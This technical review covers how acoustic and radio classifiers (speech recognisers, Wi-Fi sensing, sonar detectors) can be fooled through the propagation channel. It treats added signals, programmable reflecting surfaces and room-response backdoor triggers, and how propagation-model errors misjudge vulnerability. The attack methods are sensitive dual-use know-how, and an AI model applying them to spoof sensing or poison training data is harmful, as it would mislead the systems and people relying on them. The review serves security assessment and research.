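# Attacks on Acoustic and Radio Signal Classifiers Through the Propagation Environment

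## How a signal reaches a classifier, and what an attacker can change

An acoustic or radio signal classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that labels the output of a microphone, hydrophone or antenna. The label might be the word someone spoke, the kind of vessel that passed, or whether the person in the next room is walking or has fallen. Sound and radio waves spread out, bounce off walls, furniture, the sea surface and people, and reach the sensor as many overlapping copies. The channel is everything that happens to a signal between its source and the receiver. An attacker who can alter the channel, or send a second signal through it, can change the classifier's input without touching its software.

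Whether this is enough to change the label depends on which signals can reach the sensor, which acoustics and radio engineering describe, and on how the classifier responds to small or unusual changes in its input, which machine learning research describes. A mistake about either can make a classifier look safer or weaker than it is.

### From source to label

*Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensing system as a chain of mappings. An event produces a signal at the sensor, the sensor turns the signal into a measurement, software extracts features from the measurement, and an inference function turns the features into a label. The paper focuses on Wi-Fi, but the same chain also describes a sonar or a smart speaker.

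When somebody says "yes" to a smart speaker, the sound travels through the room to a microphone, which records the air pressure at one point as a sequence of numbers. *Devil in the Room* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual processing after that. Software splits the sequence into short overlapping frames and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives the frame's power at each frequency. Together, the frames form a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's power is spread over frequency as time passes. Speech systems commonly reduce the spectrogram to a few coefficients per frame, and a neural network maps those to a command or a speaker's name.

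Other systems feed the spectrogram to the network directly, as an image. Bassett, Van Dellen and Austin (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals*, simulated an underwater detector of this sort, using networks that had first learned to classify photographs. They compute the pixel for frequency ω_ℓ and time window m as

S(ℓ, m) = 10 log₁₀ | Σₖ w(k) y(mR + k) e^(−2πi k ω_ℓ / W) |²

where y is the received signal, W the length of the window, R the step from one window to the next, and w a weighting that fades out the window's edges. One second of simulated sound, 6,000 samples, becomes an image of 129 frequencies by 94 windows. The logarithm matters for what follows: if something multiplies the signal's spectrum, the spectrogram shows it as an addition of decibels.

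Wireless sensing infers a person's movement, breathing or position from changes in a radio channel, without the person transmitting anything. A transmitter sends packets containing pilot symbols, whose values the receiver already knows, and the receiver compares the symbols it receives with those values to estimate the channel. This estimate is called channel state information (CSI). *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) represents CSI as a block of complex numbers, one for each combination of receiving antenna, transmitting antenna and subcarrier (a narrow slice of the Wi-Fi band). Each number's magnitude gives the attenuation, and its angle gives the phase shift. Software then removes hardware offsets and noise, often computes a spectrogram along the time axis, and passes the result to a neural network.

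Wi-Fi receivers already make this estimate for every packet because they need it to undo the channel's distortion. Devices also send the transmitter a compressed channel report, called beamforming feedback information (BFI). Kortz and colleagues point out that devices send this report unencrypted, so any device within range can read it.

Speech recognition and Wi-Fi sensing therefore rely on the same physics but extract different information. A speech recognizer needs the information in the source signal, which the channel distorts. A Wi-Fi sensing receiver already knows the pilot symbols that were sent, so it can use them to measure the channel. An attacker who changes the channel distorts the speech recognizer's evidence, but directly alters the quantity that the Wi-Fi system measures.

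### The linear channel

When someone claps once in a stairwell, a microphone picks up the clap itself, then a few distinct echoes, then a decaying tail. This recording approximates an impulse response, which is what a receiver records when the source emits one very short pulse. The impulse response between one source position and one microphone position in a room is called a room impulse response (RIR), and the decaying tail is called reverberation. Radio engineers use the more general term multipath for the arrival of one signal along several paths with different delays and strengths.

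Any longer signal is a string of short pulses of different sizes. Suppose that the channel is linear, so that the response to a sum of signals is the sum of the responses, and that it stays the same throughout the recording. Each pulse then sets off its own scaled and delayed copy of the impulse response, and the receiver records the sum of all the copies. This operation is convolution, with the sign *, and it gives the model on which most of the field rests:

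y = h * x + n

Here x is the emitted signal, h the impulse response, n the noise and y the received signal. If the direct path has strength 1 and an echo arrives three samples later at half that strength, then h = (1, 0, 0, 0.5). An emitted signal of (2, 1) reaches the receiver as (2, 1, 0, 1, 0.5), the original followed by a copy at half size.

A Fourier transform turns convolution into multiplication, one frequency at a time:

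Y(f) = H(f) X(f) + N(f)

The channel thus acts as a filter that strengthens some frequencies, weakens others and shifts their phases. CSI is an estimate of H(f), since dividing Y(f) by the known pilot X(f) leaves H(f) plus a noise term.

In their textbook chapter *The wireless channel*, Tse and Viswanath treat linearity as a good assumption for all the radio channels they consider. Time invariance fails as soon as antennas or obstacles move relative to one another. In their example of a moving receiver near a reflecting wall, the channel takes milliseconds to change appreciably, while the delays between paths are microseconds, so an engineer can treat h as fixed at each moment but slowly changing over time. In a room, reverberation often outlasts a spectrogram frame, so sound energy from one frame leaks into the next. The multiplication still holds for the recording as a whole, but it is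 only approximate within each frame.

### Two paths, a few centimetres

The smallest interesting channel has two paths. Let the direct path have strength 1 and the reflected path strength 0.5, and let the source emit a pure tone of wavelength λ. If the reflected path is longer by a distance Δ, the received amplitude is

| 1 + 0.5 e^(−2πiΔ/λ) | = √(1.25 + cos(2πΔ/λ))

When Δ is a whole number of wavelengths, the two waves rise and fall together and the amplitude is 1.5. When Δ is half a wavelength longer, the crests of one wave meet the troughs of the other and the amplitude is 0.5. The two amplitudes differ by a factor of three, or 9.5 dB. Half a wavelength is 2.7 cm at 5.5 GHz, a Wi-Fi frequency, and 17 cm for a 1 kHz tone in air. A reflector that moves straight away from both transmitter and receiver lengthens the path on the way out and again on the way back, so at 5.5 GHz about 1.4 cm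 of movement is enough to change the amplitude from 1.5 to 0.5. This sensitivity lets Wi-Fi sensing detect breathing, but it also means that a simulation that misplaces a wall by a centimetre or two can predict a strong signal where the real one is weak.

The same interference also produces peaks and valleys across frequency. With both paths fixed, *The wireless channel* gives the step from a peak to the next valley as 1/(2T), where T is the difference in delay. A path difference of 3 m delays radio by 10 nanoseconds, which makes the step 50 MHz, and delays sound by about 9 milliseconds, which makes it only 57 Hz. A Wi-Fi channel 20 MHz wide therefore covers less than half the distance from a peak to the next valley, while a speech recording several kilohertz wide contains dozens of peaks and valleys. As a result, one wall leaves a far more detailed pattern on a voice than on a narrow Wi-Fi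 packet. The added detail can confuse a sound classifier, but it also gives the classifier more to recognise, which the backdoor attack below exploits.

### Movement and the Doppler shift

A moving reflector carries the sum of paths through peaks and valleys one after another. *Zero-Fi* (2026), a study of Wi-Fi activity recognition, expresses CSI as a sum over paths,

H(f, t) = Σᵢ Aᵢ e^(−2πi dᵢ(t)/λ)

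in which furniture and other static objects contribute constant terms and the human body contributes terms whose path length dᵢ(t) changes. (The i in the exponent is the imaginary unit; the subscript counts the paths.) The changing length turns the phase of the term, and the rate of turning is a Doppler shift: a change of frequency that a changing path length causes. Torun, Cuenca and Mostofi (2026), in *Untangling the Geometry and Speed for RF Sensing Spectrograms*, derive where it appears. A reflector moving at speed v produces a bright ridge in the spectrogram at

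f_D = ψv/λ

where ψ, the geometry factor, lies between 0 and 2 and depends on the reflector's position and direction relative to the two antennas. At 5.5 GHz, someone walking at 1 metre per second produces a ridge at 37 Hz if ψ is 2, and at 9 Hz if ψ is 0.5. A person who moves so that the total path length stays constant produces no shift at all.

Torun and colleagues prove that the true speed cannot be determined from a single ridge, because infinitely many pairs of speed and geometry give the same product. Most Wi-Fi spectrograms also lose the sign of the shift, so approach and retreat look alike. This helps an attacker, who can forge the ridge of a walking person without anyone walking, by producing a path whose phase turns at the right rate. But Kortz and colleagues argue that attacks on one feature are easy to detect in the raw data, because they leave the rest of the channel inconsistent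 with the supposed event.

### Editing an input and influencing a sensor

Much of the work on fooling classifiers began with images. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an adversarial example as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction. In the usual formulation, the attacker takes a classifier input z and looks for a perturbation δ, no larger than some limit ε, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer for z + δ. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the system and test perturbations on the surrogate.

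These terms describe what an attacker knows, and Bassett and colleagues add a distinction about what an attacker can do. An attacker with logical access can modify the classifier's input file directly, while one with physical access can influence the input only through the sensor's surroundings. The two distinctions are independent. In their submarine scenario, for example, the attacker has full knowledge of the detector's network but can only emit sound from one place in the water.

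Logical access lets an attacker change any pixel of a spectrogram without changing its neighbours. When the attack travels through the real medium to the sensor (over the air), one reflection alters many frequencies together, and one sound lasts for many frames. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested how much these correlations matter, using five network designs and four public Wi-Fi datasets. When they required perturbations to preserve the correlations that real signals have across frequency, antennas and time, attacks succeeded much less often and took more computation. They applied these constraints to existing recordings, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the constraints make attacks harder than it is of how often attacks would succeed in a real room.

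Some attacks in this field, such as that of Kortz and colleagues, aim to reproduce the measurement that a different event would have caused. A measurement that matches the genuine one would deceive even an ideal classifier, so better training does nothing against it. These attacks differ from adversarial examples, which keep the measurement close to that of the real event and exploit a weakness of the classifier that better training may help correct.

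### Three routes through the environment

An attacker with physical access can add a signal, change the channel, or arrange in advance for the classifier to misclassify signals that arrive through a particular channel.

If the attacker adds a signal A(f), the receiver gets

Y(f) = H(f)X(f) + G(f)A(f) + N(f)

where G(f) is the channel from the attacker's own loudspeaker or antenna. The attacker must control a transmitter that is close and strong enough. They must also know enough about the classifier to choose A, and enough about G for the signal to arrive in a useful form. Often they need the source signal and its timing as well. Bassett and colleagues assume all of this and calculate the interfering sound with the wave equation, the law that governs how sound pressure travels through water.

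Attackers with less knowledge have to prepare for many channels at once. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018), Yakura and Sakuma averaged over impulse responses from diverse environments. In *Imperio* (2019), Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues also modelled the path to the microphone as convolution with a room impulse response. *ClearMask* (2025), a study of protection against voice deepfakes, notes that weak added perturbations still often fail in the physical world because reverberation easily disturbs them. Timing is also an obstacle, so *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) requires its added sound to work on top of any recording, at any offset.

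An attacker who changes the channel emits nothing. They move an object, attach a reflective material or place a programmable surface, a panel of small reflectors whose reflection they can switch electronically. If this changes the frequency response by ΔH(f), then

Y(f) = (H(f) + ΔH(f)) X(f) + N(f)

A changed channel multiplies the source's spectrum, because every new or altered path carries the source's own signal, whereas an added signal is one more term in the sum. A changed channel therefore has no effect while the source is silent, and its effect stays synchronized with the source automatically. It cannot put power at a frequency the source leaves empty, apart from the small shifts that movement causes. In a spectrogram, it raises or lowers each frequency by a number of decibels that does not depend on the source's loudness. The effect of an added signal depends on its strength relative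 to what is already present. At a tenth of the existing amplitude it changes the level by less than 1 dB, but in an empty band it adds a visible line. The two kinds of change are more alike in CSI, because the receiver divides the received signal by the pilots. A changed channel then appears as ΔH, and an added transmission appears as GA/X if it arrives while the receiver is measuring the pilots.

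People also hear the two kinds of change differently. *Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compared x + δ with x * δ as ways of hiding a speaker's identity from software. Fifty volunteers judged 45% of the convolved voices to be unaltered originals, compared with 34% of the voices with a standard additive perturbation. When they noticed that a convolved voice had been altered, the reason they gave most often was obvious reverberation. The researchers processed audio files and did not alter a real room, so their results don't show what an attacker could build.

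The attainable channels are those that a given attacker can produce at the receiver. In the two-path example, an attacker who can only shift the reflector, without changing the strength of its echo, moves H around a circle of radius 0.5 centred on 1. The circle does not pass through zero, so the attacker cannot silence the tone. They also cannot choose the phase separately at each frequency, because a single delay sets all the phases. A programmable surface enlarges the set of attainable channels. Kortz and colleagues split the channel into a static part, a part due to real events and a part due to the surface, H = H_static + H_event + H_meta(c), where c lists the on-or-off state of every element. A surface with 16 by 16 elements has 2²⁵⁶ settings, but the attacker still cannot remove the static paths. They must also know how each setting changes the channel at the victim's receiver, where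 they cannot observe it, though they do not need to know the features or the classifier.

Attackers also differ in whether they can vary the channel while the sensor is running. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separates static attacks, such as a fixed reflective tag, from dynamic attacks, which modulate the signal over time. It classifies both as attacks on the sensing target, but this report treats a tag as a change to the channel because it acts on the wave between transmitter and receiver. A fixed tag can distort a radar echo, but an attacker needs to vary the channel with controlled timing to imitate breathing or walking.

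The remaining route is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. NIST therefore lists control of both training data and test data among the requirements for this attack. The trigger can be an added sound, such as the dog bark or siren that *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* suggests, or it can be the channel. In *Devil in the Room*, Chen and colleagues convolve some training speech with a room's impulse response, h, and give those samples a false label. Ordinary speech, x, in that room then carries the trigger, T(x) = h * x, without a loudspeaker or any change to the walls.

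A feasibility test used the measured room impulse response (RIR) of a 6 m long meeting room as the trigger for a backdoor, and two speech networks learned the backdoor when 10% of the training data was poisoned. The attacker must be able to alter training data and later speak in the room. They need to know the room's dimensions, its wall materials and the device's position, but nothing about the network. Legitimate users' speech picks up much the same echo, so the attacker must also keep it from activating the backdoor. The room has to stay roughly as it was, because new wall materials or a different furniture layout would change the trigger.

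## Modelling propagation to judge how vulnerable a classifier is

An attacker can mislead a classifier through its surroundings only if they can produce a propagation channel that changes the classifier's output. Researchers cannot build and test every channel an attacker could produce, so they calculate most of them with a propagation model. Any error in that model carries over into the assessment of how vulnerable the classifier is.

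### The worst attainable channel

Let f be the classifier, x a signal whose true label is t, n the noise, and 𝓗 the set of attainable channels. The classifier's vulnerability on x is its worst loss over that set:

V(x) = max over h in 𝓗 of L( f(h * x + n), t )

The loss L grows as the answer gets worse. In its simplest form it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so V(x) is 1 as soon as a single attainable channel fools the classifier. An ordinary robustness test estimates the average loss instead, with h drawn at random from a distribution P of everyday channels:

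A(x) = average over h from P of L( f(h * x + n), t )

A maximum is never smaller than an average over the same channels, and it can be much larger.

An attacker with a programmable surface can choose a new channel for each signal, and so can cause more errors than one who mounts a fixed reflector and must choose a single channel for all signals in advance. Suppose one reflector position causes errors on 30% of signals and another position causes errors on a different 30%. A reflector fixed in either position causes errors on 30% of signals, but an attacker who knows which signal is coming and can switch between the two positions causes errors on 60%.

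Random tests provide little information about this maximum. If one channel in a thousand fools a classifier, a test on 1,000 random rooms will miss every harmful channel 37% of the time. Even a test without a single mistake shows, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 channels from that distribution are harmful. This is reassuring for a user in a random room, but an attacker searches for the harmful channels. The 16 by 16 programmable surface described above has 2²⁵⁶ settings, so if one in a thousand fooled the classifier, the attacker would have about 2²⁴⁶ to choose from.

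The clearest measurements of the gap between random and worst-case distortions come from images. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. Standard classifiers did reasonably well on random rotations and shifts. When they tested each picture at all 775 combinations of angle and shift on a grid and kept the worst result, accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs.

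They also tried the usual shortcut of following the gradient of the loss uphill from a random starting point. This often missed the worst case because the loss had many separate peaks. A moving reflector probably creates the same difficulty. If it moves 1 m directly away from a Wi-Fi transmitter and receiver, the path grows by 2 m and the received amplitude passes through about 37 peaks at 5.5 GHz. A gradient search that finds no attack is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

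One theoretical reason for the gap is that, in a space of many dimensions, a random step runs almost parallel to the flat boundary that a linear classifier draws between two labels. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions, in which random noise must be at least 15 times larger than a worst-case perturbation to do comparable harm. An attacker in a room falls between these two cases, because they can physically perturb the signal in only some directions. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) treats a related case, where the attacker is limited to a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions out of d. For a flat boundary, the smallest successful perturbation is then typically about √(d/m) times the unrestricted one, or ten times for m = 25 and d = 2,500. The channels attainable in practice do not form a random subspace, so the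 formula shows only that a few degrees of freedom can recover much of the worst case.

### Ordinary reverberation as the baseline

Judging the effect of an attack requires knowing the classifier's error rate in an ordinary room where nobody interferes. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) measured this for speech recognisers by convolving newly recorded speech with simulated responses of 14 furnished rooms. It reports the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The mean across 15 leading systems was 4.4% for speech without a simulated room, 10.1% in rooms with little noise and 41.3% in rooms with strong noise, so noise added far more errors than reverberation alone. The systems differed by less than 2 percentage points without a simulated room and by almost 30 in the noisiest condition. Error rates were 1.3 to 2.7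 points higher on average when the talker moved.

Other tests isolate the effect of reverberation. Goswami (2026), in *RIR-Mega-Speech*, ran the speech recogniser Whisper small on 1,500 pairs of clean and reverberant recordings. Reverberation raised its word error rate from 5.2% to 7.7%. Mousavi, Ivry and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorPrompt*, gave three audio-language models multiple-choice questions about recordings. Reverberation with a decay time of 1 second lowered the unmodified models' accuracy by 3.9 to 11.3 points. The models kept their original answer on only 68% to 85% of questions, so many more answers changed than the drop in accuracy suggests. Some changed from one wrong option to another, which also matters to an attacker who wants a particular wrong label.

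The baseline also depends on the model and the recordings. In *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), one speaker-recognition network held up in simulated rooms with decay times below 1 second, while another failed badly above 0.25 seconds. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, found that several leading recognisers reproduce a public test set's transcripts even where the audio contradicts them or is missing, and that adding noise and reverberation does not always stop this. The sets they examined include LibriSpeech, the source of Goswami's recordings. Error rates on reverberant copies of such sets may therefore be too low, a problem that Saini and colleagues avoid by keeping their recordings private.

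### One gain and one delay

The simplest propagation model takes the distance between source and receiver and returns a single weakened, delayed copy:

y(t) = a x(t − τ)

The delay τ is the distance divided by the wave's speed, and in open space the gain a is inversely proportional to distance. This model takes very little computation, but it omits all echoes, so it works only when the direct path dominates, as it does for a microphone close to the mouth. Such a channel shifts the whole spectrogram in time and makes it uniformly brighter or darker, which many systems correct for. An assessor who used this model would underestimate the threat from changing the channel, because the model predicts no effect, and overestimate the threat from sounds added by an attacker, because it predicts that they arrive undistorted.

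Even with a single path, an attack that depends on phase requires precise distances. A path error of Δ shifts the phase by 360° × Δ/λ. The table shows this shift for an error of 1 cm. The last column gives the share of the original amplitude that remains when an attacker tries to cancel a wave with an equal and opposite one whose path is off by 1 cm.

| Signal | Wavelength | Phase error from 1 cm | Amplitude left after cancellation |
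|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kHz sound in water | 150 cm | 2° | 0.04 |
| 1 kHz sound in air | 34 cm | 10° | 0.18 |
| 2.4 GHz radio | 12.5 cm | 29° | 0.50 |
| 5.5 GHz radio | 5.5 cm | 66° | 1.09 |
| 8 kHz sound in air | 4.3 cm | 84° | 1.34 |

At 1 kHz in air, the attacker still removes more than four fifths of the amplitude, but at 5.5 GHz the same path error makes the received signal slightly stronger than it was before the attack. To keep the phase error within 30 degrees, the path error must stay below a twelfth of a wavelength, which is 4.5 mm at 5.5 GHz and just under 3 cm for a 1 kHz sound. A change in temperature alone can exceed this limit. Warming the air by 1°C speeds sound up by about 0.18%, which over 5 m has the same effect as shortening the path by 9 mm and shifts the phase of an 8 kHz tone by about 74 degrees.

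### Random fading

Radio engineers often model echoes statistically rather than individually. If many echoes of similar strength arrive with unrelated phases and no direct path stands out, the received amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution. Rician fading adds one steady path, and its K-factor is the power of that path divided by the total power of the others. With K = 0, it becomes Rayleigh fading. These models need only a few inputs, such as K, the spread of the delays and the speed of movement, and can generate any number of random channels with very little computation.

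These models describe how received power varies as a phone moves. In Rayleigh fading, for instance, the power drops at least 20 dB below its average about 1% of the time. But the models include no walls, reflectors or attacker, so they can't be used to determine whether someone with one reflector could cause such a drop on purpose and sustain it. They define an ordinary distribution P but not the attainable set.

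Propagation models are better suited to testing whether an attack survives a change of channel. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies systems that recognise a transmitter by small flaws in its hardware. Attack models trained on most of the simulated multipath channels usually kept success rates near 100% on other channels. Success rates for those trained with noise alone, or on one of the two indoor office channels, fell to about 80% in some cases. *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026) attacks a radio link whose encoder and decoder are neural networks, rather than a classifier of events. The attack still raised the error rate under simulated Rayleigh and Rician fading. Fading also increased errors without an attack, and the paper attributes part of the high error rate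 to propagation, so the attack's effect is the difference between the error rates with and without it.

### Image sources and ray tracing

The image-source method is the simplest model that includes a room. A flat wall reflects sound as if a second source stood behind it. The program mirrors the source in all six walls of a box-shaped room, mirrors those images again, and adds one delayed and weakened pulse for each to produce a room impulse response. Schönherr and colleagues needed ten input numbers for this: three room dimensions, three coordinates each for source and microphone, and the decay time T60, in which the sound level drops by 60 dB. The number of images grows with the cube of the response's duration. Half a second in a room of 86 cubic metres produces about 250,000 images, which a computer still handles easily. The method leaves out furniture, rough surfaces and diffraction (the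 bending of waves around edges).

Schönherr and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacks computed with this simple model also worked in more complicated real rooms. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), simulating responses from 128 rooms instead of one made almost no difference, and the paper suggests that the relative position of loudspeaker and listener matters more than the room's specifications. Both results concern attacks that tolerate many different channels, for which a roughly realistic spread of echoes may be enough. An assessor needs a more accurate simulation to conclude that a classifier is safe, because a small error in the simulated channels can make the assessor miss the one that fools it.

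Ray methods become unreliable at low frequencies, where a room responds strongly at a few separate resonances. The usual limit is the Schroeder frequency,

f_S = 2000 √(T60 / V)

with T60 in seconds and the volume V in cubic metres. A room of 86 cubic metres with a decay time of 0.5 seconds has a Schroeder frequency of about 153 Hz. Below it, the individual resonances dominate, and above it they overlap so heavily that a statistical or ray description becomes reasonable. Smaller and more reverberant rooms have higher limits.

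Ray simulations can be inaccurate even above the Schroeder frequency. For *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) measured 72 responses in two rooms, copied the rooms in three simulators, and ran three audio algorithms on the measured and simulated responses. Two of the algorithms removed reverberation and the third estimated a talker's distance. Scores on simulated and measured rooms correlated at 0.73 to 0.92 for a solver of the wave equation, 0.57 to 0.77 for a detailed ray method, and only 0.10 to 0.56 for simple ray tracing. The rooms' calculated Schroeder frequencies were mostly between about 120 and 390 Hz, below most of the speech band. The simple ray tracer also had cruder descriptions of the walls and the loudspeaker, so its low correlations are not due only to its use of rays. The researchers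 work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave solver and the detailed ray method.

Radio ray tracing applies the same principle to arbitrary shapes. *Differentiable High-Performance Ray Tracing-Based Simulation of Radio Propagation with Point Clouds* (Vaara, Sangi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that takes a three-dimensional scan of a room, with a material label for each point, and finds the paths between two antennas. A second program computes the impulse response from those paths. Finding paths with up to five bounces took about 85 milliseconds per pair of antennas on a consumer graphics card. To save time, the simulator allows diffuse scattering only at the last bounce and at most one diffraction per path.

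Such a simulator is differentiable if it also calculates how the output changes when an input, such as a wall's conductivity, changes slightly. A program can then adjust the inputs until simulated and measured channels agree. Vaara and colleagues recovered the properties of five materials this way, but they used simulated channels in place of real measurements, so the test does not show how well the method works in a real room. An assessor could use the same derivatives to search for harmful reflector settings, but this would carry the risk that Engstrom and colleagues found for gradient searches.

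Comparisons with real radio channels reveal large errors in propagation models. *Ray-Traced Augmentation for Signal Strength Based Localization* (2026) reports mean errors in received Wi-Fi strength of 5 dB at 2.4 GHz and 7 dB at 5 GHz, even after calibration. Errors of that size throw off an estimate of the transmitter power an attacker needs by a factor of three to five. Better material data would probably not help much. According to *SPARC* (2026), which studies somewhat higher frequencies, changing the assumed material properties by 30% alters each reflection or wall crossing by less than 2 dB, while the measured bias per bounce exceeds 19 dB. The paper attributes most of the error to inaccurate geometry.

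Patel (2026), in *Do Ray-Traced Cities Make a Better Channel Prior for an Unseen Site?*, shows how such errors can reverse a conclusion. Mobile-phone base stations estimate each user's channel from a few pilots, and do better if they start from realistic assumptions. In simulation, assumptions drawn from 14 ray-traced cities beat a standard statistical model for most cities. On channels measured in a real street, they did 3.2 to 4.1 dB worse than that model. The simulated channels had too few echoes, with 89% to 100% of their energy arriving in the first 160 nanoseconds, compared with 79% to 84% in the street. Patel suspects that the missing echoes come from vehicles, trees and street furniture, which the city maps lack.

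Adding diffuse scattering seemed to correct most of the error, reducing the gap to 0.3–0.5 dB. But the simulated users stood much farther from the base station than the real ones. When Patel moved them to the correct distances, the gap was about 2 dB even at the best scattering level. The wrong distances had partly compensated for the missing objects. An assessor who adjusts a model until one statistic matches can make the same mistake.

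### Solving the wave equation

A numerical wave solver divides space into a mesh and calculates the field at every point, one small time step after another. Its inputs are the geometry, the acoustic or electrical properties of each surface, and the sources. The calculated field includes the effects of diffraction, interference and resonance. The result is wrong if the input geometry is wrong, and it doesn't include the effects of anything the user leaves out of the mesh.

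The mesh must have several points per wavelength, and a common rule for simple methods is six to ten. With fewer, the simulated waves travel at the wrong speed. A speed error of 1% over a 10 m path equals a path error of 10 cm, or about 105 degrees of phase for a 1 kHz sound in air. The submarine simulation by Bassett and colleagues has about two points per wavelength at 800 Hz, the highest frequency of its sources, and they describe the mesh as fairly coarse.

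Under this rule, simulating high frequencies takes a lot of computation. At six points per wavelength, a room of 86 cubic metres needs about 460,000 mesh points for sound at 1 kHz and 240 million at 8 kHz. Doubling the highest frequency multiplies the number of points by eight, and because the time step must also halve, the computation grows sixteenfold. Wi-Fi at 5.5 GHz has about the same wavelength as sound at 6.3 kHz, so the same room needs more than 100 million points, each with electric and magnetic fields to calculate. This is why ray tracing is so common in radio research.

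Götz and colleagues stopped their wave solver at 7 kHz to limit computation. Saini and colleagues used a wave solver up to 2 kHz and a ray-based method above that, and checked the combination in one office with 44 measured responses and three wall treatments. The mean word error rate was 29.0% with measured responses and 27.7% with simulated ones, but for fragile recognisers the gap reached 12.7 points. The larger gap matters more for a security test because an attacker looks for inputs on which a classifier is fragile. Most of the FFASR team also works for Treble Technologies, whose simulator the team used.

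### Rays, modes and the parabolic equation in the sea

Sound in the sea rarely travels in straight lines, because changes in temperature, salinity and pressure alter its speed and bend its path, and the surface and seabed reflect it. All the common models therefore need the water depth, a profile of sound speed against depth, and the properties of the seabed.

Ray models trace the bending paths and return a list of arrivals with their delays and strengths. They are fast and suit high frequencies. They fail where the wavelength is not small compared with the water depth. They also fail where rays cross and the calculated strength becomes infinite, and where no ray arrives but some sound still leaks in.

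Normal-mode models treat the sea as a layer that carries sound in a limited number of patterns, each of which varies with depth in its own way and travels at its own speed. Water 100 m deep carries about 13 patterns at 100 Hz, which a computer can add up quickly, but more than a thousand at 10 kHz. The standard version assumes that depth and sound speed stay the same along the route, so it fails over a steep slope. It is also inaccurate close to the source.

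The parabolic equation is a simplified wave equation that a program solves in steps outward from the source. It can account for a sloping seabed and changing water, although the computation required rises steeply with frequency. In its usual form, it assumes that sound travels only outward and not too steeply, so it omits echoes that return toward the source. If an attacker placed a reflector behind the detector, the model would therefore miss the reflected path used in the attack.

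Reflection from a boundary such as the sea surface can change how strongly a detector receives each frequency. Suppose a source and a detector are both 10 m deep and 100 m apart. The path reflected off the surface is 1.98 m longer than the direct path, and the reflection inverts the wave. In calm water, the two arrivals nearly cancel at about 760 Hz and nearly double the amplitude at 380 Hz. If a swell raises the surface by half a metre, the cancellation moves to about 690 Hz. A simulation that leaves out the surface includes neither the interference nor its shift with the swell.

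### Measured and learned channels

Measurement avoids the problem of missing objects. The assessor plays a short pulse or a known test signal, records it, and obtains a response that includes the effect of every chair and cable in the room. This requires access, equipment and time, and each response covers only one pair of positions on one occasion. Nor does it include the channels an attacker could create by bringing in a new object.

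A measured room response also includes the responses of the loudspeaker and microphone, because the pulse passes through both, as *AS2T* (2022) notes. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole radio chain as y = R(h * F(x)) + n, where F is the effect of the transmitter's hardware, h is the channel and R is the effect of the receiver's hardware. An impulse response cannot represent the nonlinear parts of F, such as an overdriven amplifier. Radio fingerprinting classifiers are meant to identify a transmitter by F, so a study that models only h omits the features they need.

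Measurements can be wrong too. Patel first found that the statistical model did very badly in a factory hall, with a gap of 10 to 12 dB. A review traced the gap to a drifting time offset in the recordings, which had caused the analysis to keep mostly noise. After the correction, the gap was 2.1 to 2.8 dB, and the hypothesis that the first analysis had supported proved false.

A learned surrogate is a neural network that predicts the channel from a description of a place or from earlier measurements. Training needs many examples, but each prediction is fast. *AIRMap* (2025) predicts radio maps, which give the signal strength at each location, and uses measurements to correct the ray tracer's systematic errors. These maps contain no delays or phases, so they can help estimate whether an attacker's signal is strong enough but cannot replace CSI.

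Surrogates are least reliable far from their training data, and a search for the worst channel tends to end up there because an error in the surrogate can look like a weakness in the classifier. Calibrated physical models can also be unreliable away from the measurements used to fit them. Patel fitted a ray-traced model of a hallway to measurements from one part of it, and the model reproduced the spread of delays. In another part of the hallway, the channel estimator performed 4.5 dB worse with the model's predictions than with the standard statistical model.

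### How a wrong model misjudges the threat

Adding impossible channels to a modelled set that contains all attainable ones can only make V(x) too high, while leaving out attainable channels or stopping the search early can only make it too low. To claim that a classifier is safe, an assessor therefore needs a set that includes every attainable channel and a search that covers the whole set. One harmful channel is enough to show that the classifier is vulnerable, provided that somebody can produce it.

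Researchers who edit recordings directly often overstate a classifier's vulnerability, as the constrained attacks of Gopalakrishnan and Hailes suggest. In their tests, networks that recognise activities were easy to mislead, while those that identify people resisted strongly, so a result for one Wi-Fi application does not carry over to another.

An attack can also obey physical law and still work only in simulation. If the attacker optimises a signal for one exact channel and the researcher tests it in the same channel, the test cannot reveal the model's errors. Part of Patel's study is circular in this way. A simple method for predicting a moving user's channel beat neural networks by 1.8 to 12 dB, but the simulator moved users by rotating the phases of a fixed set of paths, which is the same assumption the simple method is based on. Patel warns that this method would do worse on real channels,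 by an amount the simulator cannot measure. Researchers can reduce this risk by designing an attack with one model and testing it with another.

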